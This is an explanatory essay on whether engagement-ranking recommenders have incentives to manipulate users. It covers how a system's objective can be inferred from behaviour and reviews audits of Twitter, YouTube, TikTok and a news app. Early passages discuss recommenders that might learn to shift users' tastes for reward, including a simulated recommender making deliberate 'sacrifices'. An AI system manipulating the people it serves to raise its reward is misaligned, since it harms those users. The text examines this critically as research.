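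Generative recommendation has continued to spread at Kuaishou. *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026) lists later models including OneLive, for live-streaming, and OneMall, for shopping. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, from November 2026, shows that researchers are still working on how to combine reinforcement learning with generative recommendation. Judging whether any of these systems has an incentive to change its users requires knowing how far into the future it is trained to maximize reward, which can't be inferred from the name of the technique.

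### Evidence from real users

None of the experiments above involved real users, and none showed a deployed feed learning to change people because doing so increased its reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell's claim about existing feeds therefore goes well beyond this evidence. His claim about fascism goes further still, because it also requires the effect to be large enough to change the politics of whole countries.

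Records of people's tastes changing would not be enough to show that a recommender had learned to change them. Suppose a man's feed moves over a year from mild political jokes to furious attacks, and he clicks more and more. A recommender with a long-run strategy could produce this pattern, but so could one that predicted only his next action and followed his clicks, or an election that made him angrier. Experiments that change people's feeds and measure their political attitudes can test how much feeds influence people, but they can't show that a system learned to influence them for a reward.

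A company could get better evidence by training two recommenders on the same data, one to predict the next action and the other to maximise engagement over several months. It could assign users to them at random, and later give everyone the same feed. If the two groups' tastes still differed, and the second recommender had moved its users towards tastes that led to more clicks, the incentive would be a much more likely explanation.

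The company could also look for sacrifices, which are posts the long-run system showed even though it predicted few clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender made such sacrifices in the second quarter of each session. But it also showed some unpopular articles in the first quarter, when it was only learning what the user liked, as ordinary recommenders also do. To distinguish sacrifices from this kind of learning, the company would have to retrain the system on simulated users whose tastes never change and see whether the sacrifices stopped.

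## How far an objective can be inferred from behaviour

Outsiders mostly infer the goal of a company's recommender from what its feed does, because they can rarely retrain the system or assign users to different versions. People were debating this kind of inference long before feeds existed.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British management consultant Stafford Beer thought that a system's purpose should be inferred from its behaviour. His maxim, "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID), comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. Beer reasoned that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do (quoted in Harish, 2022, *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID*).

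Beer's maxim was that the purpose of a system is what it does. In an address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called this "bald fact" and a better starting point than assuming good intentions on the part of whoever ran the system. But he did not think that a system's behaviour points to a single purpose. He described a car company that was slow to move spare parts between its repair shops. The company might have seen this as a system for keeping little money tied up in parts, but to Beer, who was waiting for his car, it was a system for not supplying them.

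In a 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander argued against the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. A cancer hospital cures only about two-thirds of its patients, although it tries to cure them all. New York's buses emit billions of pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect of carrying passengers. Alexander complained that people who use the maxim tend to pick the effect they like least and call it the real purpose.

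Many readers defended a weaker version of the maxim, that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at something else. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed but thought the maxim claims much more. He preferred to judge a supposed purpose by the behaviour it would lead us to expect. Suppose the hospital is on course to cure 70% of its patients next year. If its purpose were to cure two-thirds, it would welcome a plan to bring the rate back down to two-thirds, and it obviously would not.

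Aashish Reddy replied in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* that the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" works when an outcome comes from a system's incentives, and fails when it comes from hard limits. No reorganisation would let a hospital cure every cancer. A civil service that rewards caution could stop rewarding it, so its slowness is fair evidence of something about its purpose. A feed is more like the civil service, since X can change a weight whenever it likes. However, New York could also buy cleaner buses, and pollution is not the purpose of its buses. If someone could change an outcome but doesn't, that shows at most that they tolerate it.

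### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical version of this problem. It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best possible choice. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how to find such rewards and warned that many rewards can fit the same behaviour.

A reward of zero for every action fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit: they preferred small rewards, and rewards that made the observed behaviour clearly better than the next best option. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researcher and not from the behaviour.

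If a feed always chooses an angry post with a 4% chance of getting a reply over a calm post with a 1% chance, it could be maximising replies or anger. A pair in which the calm post is more likely to get a reply would distinguish between these two objectives.

| What the feed maximises | Angry post 4%, calm post 1% | Angry post 1%, calm post 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | Shows the angry post | Shows the calm post |
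| Anger | Shows the angry post | Shows the angry post |
| Nothing (every post earns zero) | Could show either | Could show either |

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that well-chosen experiments can remove this kind of ambiguity. An experimenter who can put the agent in any environment needs only a small number of them to identify its reward, with two exceptions. She cannot rule out the zero reward, because it is consistent with any behaviour, and she cannot discover the units, because an agent behaves the same way whether its reward is in dollars or cents. Neither matters much for deciding whether the objective is replies or anger.

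In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reached a similar result for agents whose choices are partly random. Observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments reveals its reward up to an added constant.

### Goals and mistakes

Those proofs assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that the observer knows what form its randomness takes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, which is difficult because people make systematic mistakes.

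They divide behaviour into a reward and a "planner", whatever procedure turns the reward into actions, including its errors. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, any reward fits any behaviour. If the feed in the example showed the angry post in both pairs, all of these descriptions would fit.

| What the feed is for | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Spreading anger | It picks the post that best serves this goal |
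| Spreading calm | It picks the post that worst serves this goal |
| Nothing | It shows angry posts regardless |
| Interesting its users | It picks the post it rates as most interesting, but it mistakes anger for interest |

More observations would not help decide between the first three descriptions, because all three lead to the same choice for every possible pair of posts. The fourth does too if the mistake is consistent enough.

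Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they show that preferring the simplest one doesn't help. A programmer can turn "spreads anger competently" into "spreads calm and gets it backwards" by adding just two minus signs, one to the goal and one to the planner, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

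Many people would find the last description in the table the most natural one for a well-meaning company, but it is probably the most complex, because a program for it has to specify both what interests people and exactly how the feed misjudges it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the same is true of any sensible account of a human being, although they offer this as a conjecture. Their proofs also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is very short.

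Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the assumption that failing at an achievable goal shows that the failure was desired. Beer's maxim comes close to this assumption.

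The problem affects platforms as well as their critics. When a platform treats a woman's evening of quarrelling as evidence of what she wants, it assumes she was not making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if an AI system knows nothing about a person's rationality, then whatever it does for her, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the system's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

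An observer who can also choose which beliefs to attribute to a system can explain its behaviour by an even wider range of objectives. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system has at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. For example, an observer could describe a feed that shows only angry posts as pursuing social peace in the belief that quarrels relieve tension.

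The objective of X's ranker is easier to infer than a person's, because anyone can read its planner in the code. The code rules out the possibility that the ranker is meant to promote calm but sorts the posts in reverse order. It is harder to infer the objective of the company that chose the weights, because its planner is a large number of people making decisions in meetings.

### Measuring goal-directedness

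*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum-entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal. It is a quantitative version of Dennett's intentional stance. Under this definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimising a goal.

Their main example is a mouse that finds cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and moves towards it 80% of the time. To work out what the goal "get the cheese" predicts, they take each level of success the mouse could have and find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Choosing the most random behaviour (the one with maximum entropy) avoids assuming anything about the mouse apart from its goal and its competence. They then pick the level that best predicts the real mouse and compare it with random guessing:

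goal-directedness = average of [ln P(choice) − ln(1/n)],

where P is the probability that the best prediction gives to the mouse's actual choice, and n is the number of options. Here the best prediction is also a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure shows only that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

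In an experiment with a simulated agent on a small grid, enlarging the area that counted as reaching the goal lowered the agent's score for that goal, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The same applies to feeds. Suppose a feed picks one post out of ten and always picks an angry one. If only one of the ten is angry, its score for promoting anger is ln 10, or about 2.3. If nine of the ten are angry, the score is ln(10/9), or about 0.1.

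MacDermott and colleagues mention recommenders as a possible use for their measure. Someone might suspect that a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. For such cases, they extended the measure to search a family of possible goals and give the score of the best-fitting one.

Researchers cannot calculate the measure from recordings of a feed alone, because they also need to be able to run other policies in the same environment. The score also depends on which goals they consider. If "show exactly these posts in this order" counts as a goal, every feed without randomness gets the maximum score.

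An observer may also be unable to identify the goal behind a proxy. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one variable only through a second, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. If a feed can affect advertising income only through the time people spend on the app, it will look at least as goal-directed towards time spent as towards income, even if the company cares only about income.

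*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposed a measure that is easier to compute. It compares how likely a behaviour is to arise from optimising some reward with how likely it is to arise from a less goal-directed process, such as picking behaviours at random. Xu and Rivera also trained a classifier on a language model's internal activity to distinguish between versions trained on feedback about one word fragment in each text and versions trained on feedback about every fragment. The classifier could still distinguish them on a second set of maths problems. This shows that different kinds of training leave detectable traces, but calling the difference goal-directedness requires a further argument.

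Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model. They ask whether a mouse seeking cheese wants a particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese might behave exactly like one wandering.

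They also object that the measure treats everything except the agent as a fixed environment. If two mice are after the same cheese and each watches the other, neither's behaviour makes sense alone, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This problem is severe in feeds, because writers adapt to the ranking and the ranking learns from the response to their writing.

Rajcic and Søgaard are probably right that no score can determine which of all the possible descriptions of a system's goal is the right one. But people who argue about a feed usually have only a few descriptions in mind, and they can make progress by finding cases where those descriptions predict that the feed will show different posts.

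### Three explanations for an angry feed

Suppose 70% of the posts in a feed are angry. The feed may be maximising predicted replies, which anger attracts. It may favour one political side whose posts happen to be angrier. Or it may just pass on what people write, much of which is angry. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the 70%.

| Change | Maximises predicted replies | Favours one side | Angry posts are common |
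|---|---|---|---|
| The company cuts the reply weight | Anger falls | Little change | Little change |
| The other side writes more angry posts | They rise if they attract replies | They stay low | They appear in proportion to their number |
| Anger stops attracting replies | Anger falls once the model has learned this | Little change | Little change |

Cutting the reply weight is the most direct test, but its results can mislead. If anger also attracts clicks and quotes, engagement ranking may keep a fair number of angry posts in the feed even without the reply term. If one political side's share of the feed falls along with the anger, at least part of its advantage came from replies and not from a separate preference for its politics.

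An observer who sees only the feed cannot always tell from a change in supply whether the feed favours angry posts. Suppose half of the angry posts, chosen at random, disappear. If the feed draws evenly from a pool that is 70% angry, its share of angry posts falls from 70% to about 54%. If only 20% of the pool is angry but the feed makes each angry post about nine times as likely to appear as a calm one, its share also starts at about 70% and falls to about 54%.

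To separate these cases, the observer has to compare the feed with the pool of posts it draws from, but choosing the right pool is difficult. X's system uses past engagement to gather strangers' posts before it ranks them, so its candidates may already be angrier than the posts people write. The ranking may also influence what people write. If a company cut the reply weight and writers gradually became calmer, the feed would keep changing long after the direct effect of the cut.

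Researchers can estimate how a feed's ranking would change if people stopped replying to angry posts, even though they can't make people stop. A company could remove those replies from its records, train a copy of its ranker on the rest, and see which posts the copy ranks highest. Outsiders could try something similar with the training code X released in August 2026, using simulated users who never reply in anger, though the result might not hold for the live model.

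### Telling a goal from a side effect

The changes in the table suggest a general test. If a system produces two things that usually come together, such as replies and anger, an observer can find or create a situation where it can produce only one. If the system keeps getting replies and the anger disappears, anger was a side effect. If it keeps producing anger and loses replies, anger describes its objective better. The evidence is stronger if someone blocks one route to a result and the system finds another.

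Alexander's reader Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed a similar test, based on the Catholic principle of double effect, which asks whether a system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. New York's buses pass because they would serve passengers just as well if they emitted nothing. Alexander liked the test but doubted that it always has an answer when a system consists of people who disagree. For example, if a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the donors might be happy to stop paying, but the chief executive might object.

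The answer can also depend on which part of the system the observer tests. Suppose X froze a copy of its model when insults drew many replies, and people then stopped answering them. The copy would keep ranking insults highly even though this lost it replies, much as DeepMind's agent kept following a partner that led it to the wrong spheres. By the test, anger would look like the copy's objective. The live system would learn from new replies and drop the insults, so its anger would be a side effect. However, the frozen copy could also be described as still maximising replies, but with outdated predictions. An observer cannot tell from its behaviour which description is right, although its code can show that it sorts posts by predicted replies.

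Facebook's decisions in 2020 provide a rough version of the test for a company. Facebook stopped boosting angry reactions, and its users stayed as active as before, but Zuckerberg would not extend the fix for reshared posts if it materially reduced engagement. Together these decisions suggest that engagement was the goal and anger a side effect. This is a weak defence of Facebook, however, because it had dropped a similar plan for angry reactions a year earlier.

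### What each kind of evidence can establish

Auditors of feeds rely mainly on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The scoring formula and the written rules | What the live model has learned |
| Internal documents | What the company aimed at, tested and knew | Anything that nobody wrote down or released |
| Test accounts | Whether an account's behaviour changes its feed | How the feed treats real people |
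| Donated user data | What real people saw | Which posts the system rejected, and why |

An auditor can see from the code that a formula rewards replies and has no term for politics. The code isn't enough to rule out a political tilt, because a model may learn that one side's posts get more replies. With the live model's predictions as well, the auditor could calculate how a different weight would change the ranking. For example, setting X's reply weight to zero could push a post that mainly draws replies below one that mainly draws likes. This covers only the immediate effect, before users and writers respond to the new ranking.

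Internal documents are the best evidence of what a company intended, and they may contain results from experiments that outsiders cannot run. A memo reporting what happened when a company cut its reply weight for two million users would be more informative than many recordings of feeds. But documents usually become public through leaks and lawsuits, and the people who release them tend to choose the ones that support their case. The documents also go out of date when the company changes its system.

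Test accounts let outsiders run their own experiments. A researcher can create two identical accounts, program one to reply to angry posts and the other to scroll past them, and see whether their feeds diverge. If the feeds differ consistently across enough pairs of accounts to rule out chance, the replies caused the difference. The researcher can then have some accounts reply to angry left-wing posts and others to angry right-wing posts. If both kinds of post are equally plentiful and attract equal numbers of replies, a feed that only maximises replies should change in the same way for both groups of accounts.

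Because X's ranker relies mainly on recent behaviour, a program could build a full history fairly quickly. However, programs don't get bored or offended, and their behaviour may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The company may also detect and remove the accounts.

Donated data comes from people who let researchers record their feeds, as the participants in Epstein and colleagues' study did. It shows what the system serves to people with real histories and reactions. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and the recordings leave out posts the system considered and rejected. Comparing the For You feed with the Following feed shows some of these posts, but none from accounts the user doesn't follow.

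These methods can support one another. Donated data might show that real users' feeds are angrier than the posts from accounts they follow, the code might show a large weight on replies, and test accounts might show that replying to angry posts brings more of them. Together, these findings would make a strong case that the weight on replies contributes to the anger. To measure how much it contributes, the auditor would still need the company to change the weight for some users, or to share the results if it has already run such a test.

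## What audits find that engagement ranking amplifies

Auditors usually report what a feed favours as amplification, which is how much more exposure some kind of post gets in that feed than in a named baseline. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, calculate it as

amplification = (share in the ranked feed ÷ share in the baseline − 1) × 100%.

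The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 30% of the posts in a woman's feed are angry.

| Baseline | Angry posts in the baseline | Amplification of anger |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts she follows | 20% | +50% |
| Random posts from the whole service | 10% | +200% |
| Posts with the most likes on the service | 40% | −25% |

A journalist could correctly report that this feed promotes anger, and another could correctly report that it holds anger back.

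### Choosing a baseline

Most audits of X use the chronological feed as the baseline. Users can switch to it, so the comparison shows what would change if they did. But a chronological feed favours accounts that post a lot. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed as giving each followed account exposure in proportion to how much it posts, and a random feed as doing the same for every account on the service. A ranking that shows a busy news agency less often than the chronological feed does will therefore seem to suppress news.

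In early 2023, Twitter's ranking showed users fewer posts from Reuters and more from Elon Musk than a chronological feed would have. In the feeds collected for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Reuters appeared 532 times among the chronological posts and 14 times among the ranked ones, while Musk appeared 151 times among the chronological posts and 1,387 times among the ranked ones. The newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied.

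A popularity baseline shows everyone the posts with the most likes or views, so auditors can use it to see what personalisation adds. It is a poor choice for testing whether engagement favours anger, because if anger makes posts popular, the baseline already contains that effect.

Twitter could run a cleaner comparison than outsiders can because it kept a randomly chosen group of accounts, nearly two million of them active each day, on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used this group to show that the ranked feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The results show which politicians and parties gained exposure, but little about whether the posts were hostile or whether anyone wanted them.

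### Twitter's ranking in February 2023

Milli and colleagues asked users about both. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not pick the best-looking results afterwards. They collected 1,730 pairs of feeds from 806 American users, many of whom took part more than once, between 11 and 27 February 2023.

Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts in their ranked feed while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the participant's chronological feed. On average, 2.35 posts appeared in both sets. Participants then rated the posts from both feeds together in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each post's author was, said how the post made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also said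 whether it attacked the other side and how it changed their view of each side.

The largest effect was on anger. On a scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely angry), post authors' anger averaged 0.35 in the chronological feed and 0.55 in the ranked one, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much the chronological feeds varied from one user to another. The share of posts attacking the political group opposed to the author's was 8.5% in the chronological feed and 11.6% in the ranked one.

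By the formula above, that is an amplification of about 36%. It is also one extra hostile post in every 32. If people see around 30 posts each time they open Twitter, as an earlier audit found, that is about one extra hostile post per visit. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give quite different impressions.

The ranked feeds contained about as many political posts as the chronological ones, but the political posts in the ranked feeds were 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

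Readers felt angrier too (by 0.27 standard deviations) and somewhat sadder and more anxious, but also happier (by 0.12). The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, assuming that a company's A/B tests would favour versions that bring people back in a good mood. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. After reading the ranked posts, people felt worse about the opposing political side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

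When asked whether they wanted such posts, participants rated the ranked feed very slightly above the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they preferred the chronological feed for political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations.

That last result matters because a comparison with a chronological feed cannot by itself show that a ranking works against its users. A user may follow a friend for her political posts and like the furious ones best, but have no way to request only those. A ranking that picks them out would be giving the user what they want. If this were the usual case, participants should have said they wanted the political posts Twitter picked more than those in the chronological feed, but on average they wanted them less.

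The participants were younger than Twitter's users overall and more often Democrats, and 77% leaned left. However, the effects on hostility and on feelings about the other side also held among right-leaning participants. A more serious limit is that the study compares two whole systems, so it can't show how much of the anger came from the weights on engagement. People the reader didn't follow wrote 43% of the posts in the ranked feed and 31% of those in the chronological feed (presumably reposts). Some of the added anger may have come from including more posts by strangers, before the scoring formula put the posts in order.

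The ranking also influences the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and writers learn which kinds of posts it promotes. Both would make the two feeds more alike, so the ranking's full effect over several years may be larger than the audit found.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used these ratings to test a different objective. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty posts 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. The ten highest-scoring posts formed a new feed, with ties broken at random. The researchers had not registered predictions for this exploratory analysis.

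| | Chronological | Twitter's ranking | Stated preferences | Stated preferences, hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Readers' anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Posts with out-group hostility | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Wanted by the reader (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Ranking by stated preferences removed most of the anger and hostility that Twitter's ranking had added. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from posts that attacked the reader's own side, apparently because people object to insults mainly when they are the target. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of the political posts in the stated-preference feed, compared with 34% in Twitter's. The new feed also had fewer posts from the other side than either existing feed, and a larger share from the reader's own side.

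The last column shows a variant that eases this trade-off by subtracting half a point from the score of any hostile post. A hostile post that the reader wanted then scores 0.5, which is still higher than a post the reader was indifferent to. The penalty therefore only reorders posts that got the same answer, so it doesn't reduce how well the feed matches stated preferences. The variant cut attacks on the other side to 17% of political posts, without raising exposure to the reader's own side. The match might have been worse if the survey had allowed finer answers, because a reader who wanted two posts may still prefer the hostile one.

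The high scores in the bottom row are partly due to the method. The new feeds used people's answers about the same posts they ranked, whereas a platform would have to predict those answers for millions of unrated posts. The pool was also tiny, and half of it came from Twitter's engagement ranking. Polite posts from the other side might have done well if the pool had included more of them.

### YouTube and the route to extreme videos

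The best-known fear about recommenders is that they lead people from ordinary videos to extreme ones, and early audits of YouTube seemed to confirm it. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube, describes a program that started from videos about martial arts and tiny houses, followed the recommendations, and reached conspiracy theories. Another study in the survey found that YouTube recommended conspiracy videos less often over time, though it still recommended them to people who had started with one.

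An automated account that follows recommendations can show where they lead, but not what a person would have watched without them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) makes that comparison using Americans' browsing records. Four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

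The researchers did this for 125 histories, most of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who made up about 1% of the histories in the full sample. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist channels and largest for those who watched the most far-right material. An additional test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

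In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching videos from a moderate viewer's history. Far-right videos essentially disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, even if the account had watched 120 far-right ones. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right recommendations after 90 videos.

These experiments are good evidence that YouTube was not pulling far-right viewers further right in early 2023. They can't show what it did before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce what it calls borderline content. They also use the person's own later viewing as the baseline, and YouTube had presumably recommended some of those videos. The recommendations may be more moderate than a far-right viewer's choices and still be more partisan than a random selection of videos.

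### Why blind test accounts mislead

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show that programs can reach extreme videos by following recommendations even if real people mostly get to them by other routes.

The imaginary service has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Each video has a utility for each user, which is how much it appeals to her. Centrist videos appeal fairly widely, while far-right videos appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender has no information about politics. It finds the ten users whose viewing histories most resemble a given user's and suggests 20 videos that those ten have watched.

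In one version, a new user clicks on suggestions at random, as many test accounts do. The share of extreme videos among her suggestions grows wherever she starts. If she starts with one far-right video, the share rises from about 13% to about 17% within 20 steps. Each random click on an extreme video makes her history look more like those of the few people who seek such videos out, so the recommender suggests more of them.

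In the other version, she is more likely to click on videos that appeal to her. Most users then pass over the extreme suggestions, and the recommender makes fewer of them. To measure amplification here, the researchers use a baseline built from the user's own tastes:

relative utility of a topic = appeal of that topic's videos to her ÷ appeal of all videos to her.

Suppose far-right videos account for 5% of the catalogue's total appeal to a user. Without a recommender, she would pick them 5% of the time. If she watches them 3% of the time with a recommender, it has reduced her exposure. In the simulation, users on average watched extreme videos less than they would have without a recommender. Testing with a program that clicks at random leads to the opposite conclusion, because far-right videos make up 12.5% of the catalogue but about 17% of what the program gets.

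Videos about Japanese carpentry would behave the same way if their audience were equally small and devoted, because the explanation doesn't depend on how extreme the content is.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried only one set of parameters, and describe their result as something like an existence proof. A simple model can produce both findings, but that doesn't establish that YouTube works like the model. The simulated users also have fixed tastes, so the simulation can't show what happens when a recommender changes what people want. Still, it gives a strong reason to distrust audits in which test accounts click without preferences. This objection doesn't apply to the February 2023 audit of Twitter, which recorded the feeds of real people.

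### Test accounts with preferences

Newer audits use language models to simulate users' preferences in test accounts. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on US presidential election day. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey-based classification of American voters, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose, based on the persona, whether an account would like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account spent half its sessions in the For You feed and half in the chronological Following feed, which served as the baseline.

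The For You feed amplified toxic posts, political posts and polarising posts, which the researchers define as posts that set groups against each other in a moral conflict. It also amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas. Left-leaning posts got no significant boost overall, and right-leaning personas saw fewer of them in the For You feed than in the Following feed.

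The accounts could read replies but not write them, so X's ranker can't have learned to show them toxic posts from their own angry replies. It may have relied on what it had learned from similar users who do reply, or toxic posts may also attract likes and clicks. The For You feed also draws on posts by strangers. Morosini and colleagues point out that their ratio measures the whole effect of switching feeds, including this larger pool, and doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

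TikTok isn't centred on a comparable feed of followed accounts, so its auditors need other baselines. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) compares an account's feed with its initial feed, before TikTok had learned the account's interests. Gaming videos came to fill 67% of the feed for accounts interested in gaming, and food videos came to fill 52% for accounts interested in food. Evidently, TikTok strongly amplifies any interest it detects, including harmless ones.

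Across 323 runs for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) had new accounts watch up to 400 videos favouring one party, or none at all, and then recorded what TikTok recommended over six days. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more material from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more material from the other side than the Republican accounts did. Most of it attacked Democrats.

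To test whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular that year, the researchers built 48 models of a feed that recommends videos only by visible measures such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The real skew was considerably larger than these models predicted. Engagement could still be the cause, because TikTok's leaked formula also rewards viewing time, which outsiders can't see for each video. Ibrahim and colleagues say their data can't identify the mechanism.

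*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found a tilt in the other direction. It ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, and found that feeds about US politics drifted towards videos critical of the right. The paper suggests that events in the country may explain the drift. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2025, so perhaps attacks on whoever holds power do well, but neither audit tested this. TikTok also strongly reinforced an interest in US politics, but steered accounts interested in vaccines or climate change towards neutral videos.

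Audits may also conflict because their test accounts behave differently. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not get noticeably political feeds. Pecher and colleagues had their accounts like and bookmark relevant videos as well as watch them to the end. If test accounts do too little to reveal an interest, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the platform doesn't amplify content related to it.

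### What people want, see and click in a news app

None of these audits could compare what people asked for, what a system recommended and what they opened. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared all three using a mobile news app's internal records from January to June 2026, which covered 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks.

Users had told the app which categories of news interested them. For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was one of these. But many people choose the same popular categories, so swapping the lists of interests between users at random still gave a match 62% of the time.

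The link between recommendations and clicks was weaker. Of the 11,440 clicks that Park could check, 11.29% were on articles in the user's recommendation list for that day. A baseline that drew lists of the same length from all the articles recommended to anyone that day would have matched 9.13%, and two popularity baselines gave 9.52% and 8.85%. The personalised lists matched about 250 more clicks than the first baseline predicts. The recommender may not have caused even these extra clicks, since the records don't show whether the user saw the list before clicking. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, including 65% through headline sections.

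People also clicked on a narrower range of articles than the app recommended. The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicks. Part of this gap arises because people click on fewer articles than they are recommended, and someone who opens three articles can't cover ten categories. When Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks, most of the difference in variety disappeared, though clicks remained more concentrated.

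The app's records have no labels for political leaning or hostility, so they can't show whether the app amplified divisive news. They do show how easily an audit could misjudge such an app. An auditor who saw only the recommendations would describe the news as varied, while seeing only the clicks might lead an auditor to blame the recommender for a narrowness it mostly didn't cause.

### Divisive and extreme content

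The audits of Twitter and YouTube seem to disagree partly because some measured divisive content and others measured extreme content. Content is divisive if it sets groups against each other, and extreme if it takes a position far from most people's. For example, a senator's post calling her opponents traitors is divisive even if her views on tax are ordinary, while a calm lecture in favour of abolishing elections is extreme even if it attacks nobody.

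A system that ranks by predicted engagement is likely to treat the two differently. Millions of people recognise the senator, and many will cheer or answer back. Hardly anyone wants the lecture, so the model will predict little engagement with it except from people who already watch such things. On this account, engagement ranking should amplify hostility between the main political camps for a great many users, and show extreme content mainly to the few who seek it out. This would fit both Twitter's extra hostility and YouTube's moderate recommendations.

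The TikTok audit of the 2024 election partly fits this. Accounts on both sides were shown more videos attacking the opposing party than videos supporting their own, and the attacks were between mainstream parties. But the attacks did not get more engagement per view than the supportive videos, and they got fewer comments. If TikTok favoured the attacks because of engagement, it was probably not because each viewer was more likely to comment.

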